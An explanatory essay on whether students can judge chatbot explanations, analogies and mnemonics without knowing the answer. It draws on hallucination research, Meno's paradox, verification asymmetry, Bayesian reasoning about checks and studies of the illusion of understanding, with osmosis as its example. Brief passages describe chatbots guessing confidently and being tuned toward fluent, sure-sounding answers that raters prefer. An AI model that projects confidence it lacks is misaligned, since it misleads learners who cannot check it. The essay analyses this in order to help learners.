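# Can a learner judge an AI explanation, analogy or mnemonic without already knowing the answer?

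## What a learner is judging in an explanation, an analogy or a mnemonic

Many students now use large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, as private tutors. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. It found that 61% had used an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, up from 36% in the 2024 survey, making this the most common use listed. Someone who asks for an explanation is usually a novice, meaning a learner who could not yet produce the right answer or explanation unaided, and so is often poorly equipped to judge the reply. The same is true of someone who asks for an analogy or a mnemonic, which chatbots also readily supply.

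Suppose a first-year biology student who has never studied osmosis asks a chatbot for an explanation, an analogy and a mnemonic, and gets ordinary revision material. The chatbot explains that when a membrane lets water through but holds back dissolved salt, water flows towards the saltier side, because water is less concentrated there and spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. Its analogy is a doorway between a packed room and a half-empty one. People wander about at random, more of them leave the packed room than enter it, and eventually the rooms are equally full. Its mnemonic is for *hypotonic*, which describes a solution with less dissolved material than the cell it surrounds. The word sounds like *hippo*, and a cell in such a solution swells up like a hippo.

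She can see that the explanation is clear and does not contradict itself. She knows how people spread out through a doorway, and tomorrow she will find out whether she remembers the hippo. She cannot tell that the explanation gets the direction of the flow right but its cause wrong. Nor can she tell that the analogy has the same fault and also wrongly implies that the two sides become equal. With pure water on one side of the membrane, they never do, and if anything stops the flow, it is the pressure that builds up on the salty side. She also cannot tell that the mnemonic is correct.

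### Three kinds of help

An explanation answers a question about why or how something happens, often by naming causes, as Lombrozo and Vasilyeva point out in *Causal Explanation*. Lombrozo writes in *The structure and function of explanations* that explanations also fit new information into what a person already believes, in a way that helps her generalise. A student who understands why a cell swells in pure water can work out what salt does to a slice of cucumber.

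The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across two different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The familiar side is the base, and the side the learner wants to understand is the target. In an example from *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012), a plumbing system is the base and an electric circuit is the target. People use an analogy by inferring that something they know about the base is also true of the target. "The rooms end up equally full" is such an inference, and it fails for the membrane. Gentner warns that analogical inferences "are not guaranteed to be correct", and this applies to a good teacher's analogies as much as to an AI's.

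A mnemonic is a memory aid that ties something hard to remember to something easier. The hippo is a keyword mnemonic, a well-studied type that links a new term to a simpler word that sounds like it, then connects that word to the term's meaning. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) gives the example of *benevolent*, which means kind and sounds like *benefit*. A boss who gives employees benefits is kind. The link gives no reason for the fact. Hippos don't make cells swell, so the student cannot work out the biology from the animal, and the mnemonic is accurate only if the claim it helps her remember is accurate.

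### The idea that the help tests itself

A student can try out an explanation, an analogy or a mnemonic for herself, though this may not be enough to judge it. If a chatbot tells her the year in which someone first measured osmotic pressure, she can only believe it or look it up. If it explains osmosis, she can follow the steps, check whether they fit what she has seen in the kitchen, and apply them to a practice problem. She can work through an analogy and see whether it helps her understand the membrane. She can test a mnemonic by covering the page the next day and seeing whether she remembers it.

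Recall on the next day is a good test of whether a mnemonic is memorable, and a student can run it without an expert. An explanation also touches more of her existing beliefs than a date does, so a wrong one has more chances to contradict something she knows. But remembering a mnemonic doesn't show that it is correct. If a chatbot had written that a cell in a *hypertonic* solution (one with more dissolved material than the cell) "gets hyper and puffs up", she might remember that just as well, even though the cell would shrink.

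### Fidelity and usefulness

A learner is judging the fidelity and usefulness of an explanation, analogy or mnemonic. Fidelity is whether it agrees with the facts it is supposed to teach. Usefulness is whether it helps her understand, remember or solve problems, as measured by her performance.

Her opinion is a weak substitute for that measure. The SMART researchers had 45 students learn vocabulary for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam, from flashcards with mnemonics that a version of the language model LLaMA-2 had written. Students rated the mnemonics, and the app counted how many turns each student needed before she could give the word's meaning. Ratings and turns were almost unrelated (the correlation was −0.06, and it would have been strongly negative if ratings predicted learning well). The students could not tell which mnemonics were helping them at the time. The count covers only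 short-term learning, though, so a mnemonic they liked might still help a month later.

Fidelity and usefulness don't always occur together, and osmosis provides examples of nearly every combination. The definition in *Teaching about Water Relations in Plant Cells* is both true and helpful. It describes osmosis as the flow of a solvent across a semipermeable membrane from lower to higher solute concentration. A student who knows the terms can use it to predict that a cell will swell in pure water and shrink in strong brine.

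An explanation can be true and still not help. For dilute solutions, the pressure needed to stop osmosis is ΔP = RTΔc, where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and Δc the difference in the concentration of dissolved particles, but this does nothing for someone who cannot yet read the equation. A true statement can also mislead by what it omits. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave one group of Chinese high-school pupils textbook explanations alone and another group the same explanations with analogies from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the researchers had judged the analogy for the immune response free of error, yet pupils who had it scored 27 percentage points lower on one question about that response. The textbook says which cells recognise an invader and which release antibodies. The analogy covered only the release, and some pupils seem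 to have concluded that the antibody-releasing cells also do the recognising. With 22 pupils in each group, the gap is about six pupils on one question out of twenty, so the result illustrates how an accurate analogy can mislead but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The chatbot's explanation of osmosis as water spreading down its own concentration gradient is *false and helpful for now*. It gives the right direction of flow, and a student who believes it will get most first-year questions right. It fails later because it implies that the flow depends on which substance is dissolved, since different molecules displace different amounts of water. In dilute solutions, only the number of dissolved particles matters. Measurements also show far more flow through membranes with water-filled pores than diffusion could carry. Kramer's *Osmosis Confusion* quotes a biologist who in 1966 wanted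 textbooks to drop this "deceptively simple" idea, but widely used textbooks still print it.

The belief that water moves from the hypertonic solution to the hypotonic one is *false and unhelpful*. It reverses the flow, so every prediction it gives about swelling and shrinking is wrong. *Freshman Biology Majors' Misconceptions about Diffusion and Osmosis* (Odom and Barrow, 1993) recorded this belief among students.

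A learner who keeps whatever helps her will discard the reversed flow as soon as someone marks her answers. She will keep the diffusion story, and she may well discard the equation.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot can deliver any of the four in the same even prose. Its false answers are usually called hallucinations, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines as plausible falsehoods and traces to two stages of a model's training.

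In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text so that it produces similar text. The model learns patterns in the text, such as spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so although the model can easily produce a date in the right format, if the training text hardly mentions a person, almost nothing in that text separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining. The argument assumes error-free training text, whereas real text contains many errors.

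Developers then tune the model and measure it on tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so tuning for these tests favours guessing. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

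Answers sound confident partly because developers also tune models on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. Learners respond to the tone as the raters did. In Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Tiffany Li observes that an eloquent, confident chatbot appears competent and so induces trust. Participants in her experiment had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error that she had planted.

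It is unclear how far developers can fix this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Those signals help a student only if the wording of the answer reflects them.

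Thousands of books describe osmosis, unlike a stranger's birthday, so the greater danger is that the books are wrong. A model that has learned from textbooks containing the diffusion story will probably repeat it, and it won't be guessing when it does. Analogies carry a further risk because the model has to build a comparison as well as repeat facts. Only 16 of the first 30 analogies that GPT-4o produced for Shao and colleagues were correct. That model is now several generations old, so the share may have risen.

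### Internal and outside checks

The student can check the output in two ways. An internal check uses only the output, which she searches for contradictions, missing steps or a term that changes its meaning halfway through. An outside check uses something the model did not supply, such as a textbook, a calculation or a case whose outcome she knows.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer-engineering students to describe how they identify hallucinations. A little over half of the usable comments described direct judgement, for instance that the answer "doesn't make sense". The rest described some kind of verification. Seven in ten of those, or roughly a third of all usable comments, involved another source, such as lecture slides, a book or running the code. Most of the other verification comments described asking the same model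 the question again or asking how confident it was. These belong with the internal checks, because everything the student compares comes from the model.

Asking the model again catches some errors. It would have exposed the birthday, since the dates kept changing, but it would probably not expose the diffusion story, which the model is likely to repeat every time. Reading closely for contradictions also catches only some errors. Among GPT-4o's 30 analogies, Shao and colleagues found only one that contradicted itself outright and about seven in which the same object played two different roles. About seven (some analogies had more than one fault) misrepresented the scientific concept, which a reader can't detect without knowing something about that concept. Gentner's criteria for judging an analogy require its inferences to be structurally consistent, which a novice can at least try to check,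 and not to contradict existing information about the target, of which she has very little.

A learner can find out more with outside checks, but each check is limited by the experiment or source it uses. If a student puts a raisin in a glass of water, it swells because the sugar is inside. This shows her which way the water moves, but not why. If she looks up the cause in a textbook, she may find the mistaken diffusion explanation there and become more confident in it.

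The question is which of these properties a novice can assess, by what means, and how well. A check is discriminating, and so worth running, if right answers usually pass it and wrong answers usually fail. If a student finds nine in ten correct explanations clear, and nine in ten incorrect ones too, she can't use clarity to tell them apart. The philosopher J. D. Trout holds that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The raisin is a much better check on the direction of the flow, because its swelling rules out any explanation that predicts it should shrink. It is no better than the feeling of clarity as a check on the cause of the flow.

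## Whether one can recognise a right answer one could not have given

A sceptic would say that the biology student's trouble has little to do with osmosis, and that no novice can judge the answer to a question she couldn't have answered herself. The argument runs:

1. To judge whether an answer is right, a person must compare it with the truth.
2. A novice does not have the truth, which is why she asked.
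3. Therefore a novice cannot judge whether an answer is right.

The conclusion follows, and a novice is almost by definition someone who doesn't know the truth. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to show that a person can judge an answer without comparing it with the truth.

### Meno's paradox

A version of this argument dates from about 385 BCE. In Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), Meno, a young aristocrat, tries to define virtue, and Socrates refutes every attempt while saying that he has no idea what virtue is either. Meno asks how Socrates can search for something he knows nothing about. Even if Socrates happened to find it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates turns this into a dilemma in which nobody can inquire about what he knows, because he already knows it, or about what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to inquire about.

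Socrates' version leaves out Meno's point about recognition, which is the one that matters to a student reading a chatbot's reply. The summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* includes the point that someone who does not know the answer cannot recognise it even when another person gives it to her.

The part about searching rests on an ambiguity. Wabash Center's *A Puzzle about Definitions* points out that "you know what you're looking for" can mean that you know the question or that you know the answer. A student who asks why a cell swells knows the question but not the answer, so she can ask and has a reason to. This doesn't resolve Meno's worry about whether she can recognise a right answer when she gets one.

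Plato's own response begins with a story that the soul learned everything in earlier lives, so that learning is really remembering. Socrates supports the story with a demonstration. He later declines to vouch for the story's details, but the demonstration doesn't depend on them. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry, how long the side of a square with twice that area would be. Plato has the slave answer confidently that it would be four feet. They draw that square, count, and find an area of 16 square feet instead of eight. The slave then tries three feet, gets nine square feet, and admits that he doesn't know.

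Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square. Plato has the slave count again, and the tilted square comes to four half-squares of two square feet each, or eight square feet. The side the slave was looking for is the diagonal of the original square, about 2.83 feet long. He had no means of working out that length, but by counting he could reject four feet and three feet and accept the diagonal.

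The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* reads the dilemma as depending on a false choice between complete knowledge and pure ignorance. The slave was in between, since his other beliefs already implied the right answer. The Stanford entry offers much the same solution, which is that the person asking knows enough to recognise a correct answer but not enough to produce it.

This is a good reply to the claim that a novice can *never* judge an answer, but it does less to solve Meno's original problem. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno was using Socrates' own strict requirements for a definition to show that people can neither propose nor recognise one. Plato showed that recognition is possible by choosing a question whose answers are easy to check by counting squares. A definition of virtue can't be checked that way, and Socrates and Meno never find one.

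### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

The mathematician Carl Pomerance describes another such question in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996). In a high-school contest around 1960, he had five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. That was enough time to try every possible divisor up to about 90, but he spent the first couple of minutes looking for a clever method and failed to solve the problem. The clever method is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

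Few people would find the prime factors of 8,051 in five minutes, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If a chatbot offered 87 × 93, which looks just as plausible and also ends in a 1, the same check would give 8,091. The gap between finding and checking becomes enormous with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, while a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

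The sceptic's first premise is therefore false. A student who multiplies 83 by 97 checks the answer against a condition in the question, that the product must be 8,051, without already knowing the factors. She can do this because she knows how to test that condition and because wrong answers fail it. She doesn't need to know how the chatbot got the numbers or whether it is usually good at arithmetic. Pomerance makes the same point about factoring methods, which mathematicians can use without proving that they work in general, because anyone can check the resulting factors.

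Even here, multiplying the factors confirms only that their product is 8,051, so the answer 1 × 8,051 would also pass. If the question asks for prime factors, the student also has to check that each factor is prime, which for 83 and 97 means trying to divide each by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

Several things people ask chatbots for are like this. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists computer code, which a user can run; simple calculations, which she can repeat on a calculator; formal proofs, which she can check with a program such as Lean; and web addresses, which she can click. Each of these checks has the same limit as the multiplication. Clicking a link shows that the page exists, but she still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. By contrast, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

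Most explanations can't be checked the way factors can be checked by multiplying them. The question "Why does water cross the membrane?" contains no condition, like "the product must be 8,051", that the right cause meets and the wrong ones don't. The student can work out what an explanation predicts and see whether it happens, but a false explanation can make the same prediction as the true one, as the diffusion story does about the raisin. To tell the two apart, she needs a case where they predict different things, such as the rate of flow through a membrane with water-filled pores. She would have to know the rival explanation to know that she should look at this case, and a novice is unlikely to know it.

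An explanation also makes several claims at once, and confirming one may provide no evidence for the others. Watching the raisin swell doesn't confirm the whole paragraph a student read about osmosis, though she may naturally feel that it does.

### Between a sum and an explanation

Many answers are harder to check than a product but easier than a cause. They also differ from one another, so *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens".

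A crossword solver who can't think of an answer to "French river (5)" is offered SEINE. It has five letters, but so do LOIRE, RHONE and MARNE. If a crossing word supplies the final E, all four still fit, so the letter doesn't help her choose. If one supplies an initial L, only LOIRE fits. The value of a crossing letter depends on how many of the wrong answers it rules out, and on whether the crossing word is itself correct.

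A step in a proof looks more like the multiplication, because there are rules for what may follow from what. A well-known "proof" that 2 = 1 starts with a = b, where neither is zero. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b, and since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. A learner who knows that she may divide both sides of an equation by the same quantity will accept the division unless she also knows that the quantity must not be zero and notices that a − b is zero. She can tell from the absurd conclusion that something has gone wrong, but she would have had no such sign if the conclusion had been plausible.

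A learner might also accept a valid step by luck. The Stanford entry describes a student who correctly guesses that a step in his proof is valid. He has proved the theorem, but he doesn't know it is true.

A diagnosis is the closest of these to an explanation, since it names a hidden cause for visible effects. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a sore throat that he has a bacterial infection. He can compare the description with his symptoms, but viral infections cause much the same ones. He can see whether he recovers after taking antibiotics, but most sore throats clear up within about a week without them. A wrong diagnosis would probably pass both checks. A throat swab is a far better test, because people who don't carry the bacteria rarely test positive. But he can't analyse a swab himself, and he has to know the test exists to ask for one.

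### What a passed check is worth

Probability theory gives a way to state the difference between the swab and the recovery. Let p be the chance that an answer is right before anyone checks it. Let a be the share of right answers that pass the check, and b the share of wrong answers that pass it. The chance that an answer is right, given that it has passed, is

P(right | passed) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

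The top line counts the right answers that pass. The bottom line counts everything that passes, right or wrong.

Suppose a chatbot is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and right answers pass the student's check 95% of the time (a = 0.95). Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 855 of those pass. If wrong answers pass 80% of the time (b = 0.80), 80 of the 100 wrong answers also pass, so 855 of the 935 passed answers are right. Passing the check therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 90% to 91.4%, even though right answers nearly always pass. If b = 0.10, only ten wrong answers pass, and the chance rises to 98.8%. About one passed answer in 12 is wrong with the weak check, compared with about one in 87 with the strong one.

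The recommendation to use discriminating checks means choosing checks with a high ratio of a, the chance that a right answer passes, to b, the chance that a wrong one does. If the two are equal, the formula returns p, the probability the learner started with, and she has learned nothing by checking. If b is zero, as when someone correctly multiplies two proposed factors, an answer that passes is certainly right, however unreliable its source. A novice usually notices that right answers pass, for instance that good explanations tend to make sense to her, but a high a is not evidence that b is low.

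An answer that fails the check may still be right. In the same example, 45 right answers fail. With b = 0.80, only 20 wrong answers fail, so a failed answer is still more likely to be right than wrong (45 out of 65, or 69%). A student who throws out an explanation because she found it confusing is in this position. Even with b = 0.10, a third of the failed answers are right.

Checking matters more when p is lower. Sixteen of GPT-4o's first 30 science analogies were correct, so p was about 0.53. With the same a, an analogy that passed the weak check would have a 0.58 chance of being correct, and one that passed the strong check would have a 0.92 chance.

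A student rarely knows p for the question she is asking, and an average can mislead her. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students after a mock statistics exam in Munich in January 2024. Although the model had the lecturers' solutions, 7% of its feedback contained an error. Current models may well do better. The error rate was under 3% when the student's answer was right and about 11% when it was wrong, so the feedback was least reliable where students most needed it. Errors also clustered by task, with two of the 38 exam tasks accounting for more than 60 of the 167 faulty texts and 13 tasks having none.

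The value of b also varies with the kind of mistake. In ten cases, GPT-4 rejected a student's correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave 30 cents. In eight others, it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as school grades), with nominal ones, whose categories don't (such as eye colour). Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to notice the currency mistake, and they worry that convincing conceptual errors will go unnoticed. They did not test either assumption. If they're right, a student who reads her feedback carefully will catch mistakes like the currency one but will still accept the conceptual errors.

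She also can't easily make up for weak checks by running more of them. Each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b. This factor is 9.5 for the strong check and about 1.2 for the weak one, so passing roughly 13 weak checks raises the odds as much as passing the strong check once. Even this assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a wrong answer that has passed one is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next. That will often be false when one person runs all the checks, because the same gap in her knowledge can let the same mistake through each time.

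The sceptic can still object that a novice doesn't know b, and that to measure it she would need a set of answers she already knew were wrong. Sometimes she can work b out without such a set, as with factoring, where the rules of arithmetic guarantee that a wrong pair of factors will fail the check. Otherwise, someone who knows the answers has to measure b for her, by giving novices right and wrong explanations and recording which ones they accept. Whether novices can judge answers therefore depends on the value of b for each check they can run.

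### How far partial knowledge goes

An optimist can accept all of this and still think the sceptic is too gloomy, because hardly any student starts from nothing. The Stanford entry gives the example of a spelling dictionary, which is useless to a perfect speller and to a six-year-old, who seldom knows more than the first letter of the word he wants. A ten-year-old knows enough to narrow down the candidates and find the right entry. The biology student has similar partial knowledge. If she has seen salt draw water out of a slice of cucumber, she can reject any explanation that implies the cucumber should swell.

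The dictionary also helps the ten-year-old because he knows that the spelling it prints, "February", is correct. By ear alone he might have been equally happy with "Febuary". His partial knowledge gets him to the right page, and his trust in the dictionary lets him accept the spelling he finds there. A student who can't trust her chatbot in the same way has to rely more on her partial knowledge.

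The optimist's better point is that students get better at checking explanations as they learn. Socrates says that the slave's new opinions are like a dream for now, but that if someone keeps asking him the same questions in different forms, he will understand the matter as exactly as anyone. A student who learns that osmosis in dilute solutions depends only on the number of dissolved particles has a new way to tell that the diffusion explanation is wrong. As she learns more, she accepts fewer wrong explanations, so b falls. She also stops rejecting right ones merely because they are unfamiliar, so a rises.

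Some evidence suggests that learners can make this kind of progress from a low starting point. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a language-model tutor that used questions to guide people with little prior knowledge through their mistakes. They resolved 64% of their errors, and 89% of those who made a mistake resolved at least one. Adding a personalised explanation of the error to a generic one made no detectable difference, possibly because novices aren't equipped to follow elaborate explanations. These resolution rates support the claim that partial knowledge is enough to begin with. They are weaker evidence about judging a tutor, because they measure how often learners corrected their own errors with the tutor's help, not how often they would have caught the tutor's errors.

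Plato's demonstration has a similar weakness, since Socrates knew the answer, asked leading questions and drew the diagonal himself. But the slave could check the result by counting the squares, and the count would have come out wrong if Socrates had drawn the wrong line. A student whom a chatbot leads to the diffusion story with equally skilful questions has no such check, and she may well feel that she worked it out for herself.

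What the student learns can also make her a worse judge. If she accepts the diffusion story, she will use it to assess the next explanation, and the correct account will look wrong. A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, also discussed in the Stanford entry, shows how reasonable this can seem. If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading, so I may as well ignore it. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows, so that she is no longer entitled to dismiss it. But this helps the student only if she takes the evidence seriously, which she is less likely to do if she thinks she has already checked the matter. Her checking will improve as she learns only if most of what she accepts is true, and that depends on how many wrong answers got through her earlier checks.

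## The feeling of having understood

Before looking anything up, a student has usually already judged an explanation by whether it makes sense to her. When Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described how they spotted hallucinations, this was the most common method. It takes seconds and works on any subject, but it helps her only if wrong explanations make sense to her less often than right ones do.

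A learner who says "It makes sense to me" may be claiming that she understands or that she has a sense of understanding, the feeling that the ideas fit together. If she understands osmosis, she can use it, for instance to work out that strong sugar syrup will draw water out of fruit. She notices the feeling as soon as she has it, but she has to try using the idea to find out whether she understands it.

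### A key turning in a lock

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that both scientists and laypeople take the feeling of having understood as a cue that an explanation is correct. He quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's remark that a good explanation "is turned back and forth like a key in a lock". Trout replies that alchemists surely felt their explanations fit like this too, as did the ancient physician Galen when he wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile. People also learn a good deal without any such feeling. In speech experiments, participants who had practised recognising words later recognised them faster in the voices they had trained with, although they thought they had been learning only the words.

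Trout points to overconfidence and hindsight, rather than truth, as sources of the feeling of having understood. In an experiment he describes, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher chances than they had to outcomes they believed had happened, and after three to six months 84% showed a bias of this kind.

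Someone who reads an explanation is also looking back from a known result. The biology student already knows that the cell swells when she reads why, so the reason seems to lead straight there. Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a friend about a psychology experiment with the result reversed, for example that a person is more likely to help a stranger when many others are present. The friend will probably supply an "obvious" reason, although the experiment found the opposite. Trout reports no trials of this conversational trick. A student might find it equally obvious that a cell swells in brine "because the salt pushes its way in", although the cell actually shrinks.

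### Clarity as a signal to stop

Trout also suggests that the feeling may prompt people to stop looking for other explanations. Nguyen bases his argument in *The seductions of clarity* on this idea and calls the feeling "clarity".

Nguyen begins with the fact that people have limited time and attention. Almost any question leads further than anyone has time to follow. A student revising for an exam could always ask one more thing about membranes, so she needs some sign that she has done enough and can turn to the next topic. Full understanding can't be that sign, because to confirm that she had it she would have to finish the inquiry she is trying to cut short. The feeling of clarity is available immediately, so Nguyen supposes that people often use it to manage their attention, continuing when they feel confused and stopping when things feel clear.

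If that is right, anyone who can produce the feeling in other people has some control over when they stop asking questions. A deceiver's account can therefore have flaws, as long as the feeling comes before the listener finds them. He also has an advantage over an honest teacher, because he can choose whichever account feels clearest, while the teacher has to stick to the truth, which may be awkward and full of exceptions. Nguyen compares the deceiver to a restaurant that can cook purely for taste because it ignores its customers' health.

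Nguyen draws partly on psychological research on fluency, the ease with which people take something in. People are more likely to accept a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. He expects readers to doubt that ease alone would make people end an important inquiry, so he also describes what real understanding feels like. People who understand a subject can sort new cases quickly, connect facts and explain them to others. A system of ideas that makes these activities feel easy will therefore feel like understanding, whether or not it is true. His examples are conspiracy theories, which offer an explanation for every event, and simple measures such as grade averages and citation counts.

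Nguyen says that this kind of argument can make his supposition only a "plausible hypothesis", and he calls for more empirical work. The largest gap is that the fluency experiments he describes measure whether people accept claims, which is weaker evidence about when they stop investigating them. Some conspiracy theorists also put great effort into their research. Nguyen could answer that they have stopped questioning the theory itself, but that would need testing too.

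Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that, in some cases, finding something clear may cause a person to believe it despite counterevidence. That could make the diffusion story even harder to dislodge after the student has stopped.

### Clarity without a deceiver

Nguyen's argument can apply to chatbots even though nobody designed them to mislead biology students about membranes. He defines a hostile environment as one whose features exploit people's weaknesses "by accident, evolution, or design". An excellent pastry shop is hostile to his attempts to eat healthily, though the baker only wants to make good pastries. Similarly, universities calculate grade averages for sound administrative reasons, and students then start to judge their whole education by them.

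Nguyen borrows the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that if makers keep reproducing a feature of an object because of its effect on people, that effect is part of the object's function, whatever the makers first intended. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so each round of tuning a chatbot on their ratings can favour answers that produce the feeling of clarity, without anyone wanting to deceive.

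The comparison is weaker on one point, because Nguyen's deceiver is free to ignore the truth, while developers also reward correct answers when they can identify them. The danger should be greatest where the people judging the answers share the student's mistake or can't check the claim. The diffusion story is a likely case, because many raters will have learned it at school.

The student may also never find out that the diffusion story is wrong. Nguyen says that people can learn to rely less on a feeling that misleads them, but only if they can see that it has misled them. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will notice when the bridges fall down, but a student who believes the diffusion story can answer most first-year questions without discovering the mistake.

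### How well people think they understand a zipper

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how far people's sense of understanding matches what they can explain. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

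The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). The feeling was therefore least accurate for how things work, which is what a student wants to know when she asks for an explanation. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, examined it in children as young as kindergartners.

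One reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Because "how it works" can mean either, she may mistake knowing how to use the speaker for understanding its mechanism. A student who gets every question about swelling and shrinking right could make the same mistake about osmosis.

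It is less clear why people's ratings drop. The usual account is that a person who tries to explain a zipper runs into the specific things she doesn't know about zippers. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Explaining something back is still a promising remedy for overconfidence, but a student whose confidence falls when she tries it may not have learned which part she misunderstood.

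These experiments began with things that people already thought they understood. They show that people can feel they understand something much better than they can explain it, but not how a new explanation from a chatbot affects that feeling or ability. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that illusions of deep understanding will increase as access becomes easier. This is a reasonable worry, but the essay doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

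### A wrong video that was as convincing as a right one

To find out whether the feeling of having understood separates true explanations from false ones, researchers have to give people both. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) gave both kinds to 149 first-semester students training to be primary-school teachers at a German university. Most had not taken physics in their last three years of school.

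Each student was randomly assigned to watch one of two videos about force. The correct one explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object can keep moving at a constant speed with no force acting on it. The other taught the common misconceptions that a moving object has force stored in it and that it stops when the force runs out. Both videos used the same narrator, animation style and golf ball example, and both lasted a little over two minutes.

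The students took a nine-question test before and after the video. Each question had two correct options and two that a person with the misconceptions would choose. Afterwards they also rated their agreement with ten statements, such as that the video was scientifically correct, that they now understood force and that they didn't need to learn more about it.

| | Misconception video (69 students) | Correct video (80 students) |
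| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct knowledge, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Misconceptions, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| Belief of having understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

The misconception video nearly doubled the students' misconceptions, yet they were as sure they had understood as the students who watched the correct video. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconceptions to be more convincing because they match everyday experience, but the small difference in that direction could easily be chance (p = 0.57). This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but judging from the published averages and their spread, the correct video is unlikely to have been more convincing by more than about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. For these students, the feeling of having understood was close to useless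 for checking which video was correct.

The students who saw the correct video learned something but kept their old misconceptions, which measured 0.33 before the video and 0.35 after. On average, they too were confident about a subject they still partly misunderstood.

The physics educator Derek Muller saw something similar with his own videos. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), students who started with wrong theories about, for example, a basketball's flight became more confident in them after watching his correct explanations. Some told him that they hadn't needed to pay much attention because they already knew how such things worked. If this happens with chatbots, a student could read a correct explanation, feel that it makes sense and become more certain of a wrong theory that it contradicts.

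Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's result may not hold for every kind of error. The idea of stored force fits what people see when a cyclist stops pedalling and the bicycle slows down, and a less intuitive falsehood might have been less convincing. The students may also have trusted both videos because they saw them in a university study. But viewers outside the laboratory seem no more suspicious. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer describe a popular German video whose narrator says that a car "has got a lot of force", which by June 2021 had nearly 600,000 views and 7,441 likes, against 153 dislikes. A student who is reassured by the likes is relying on other viewers' sense of having understood as well as her own.

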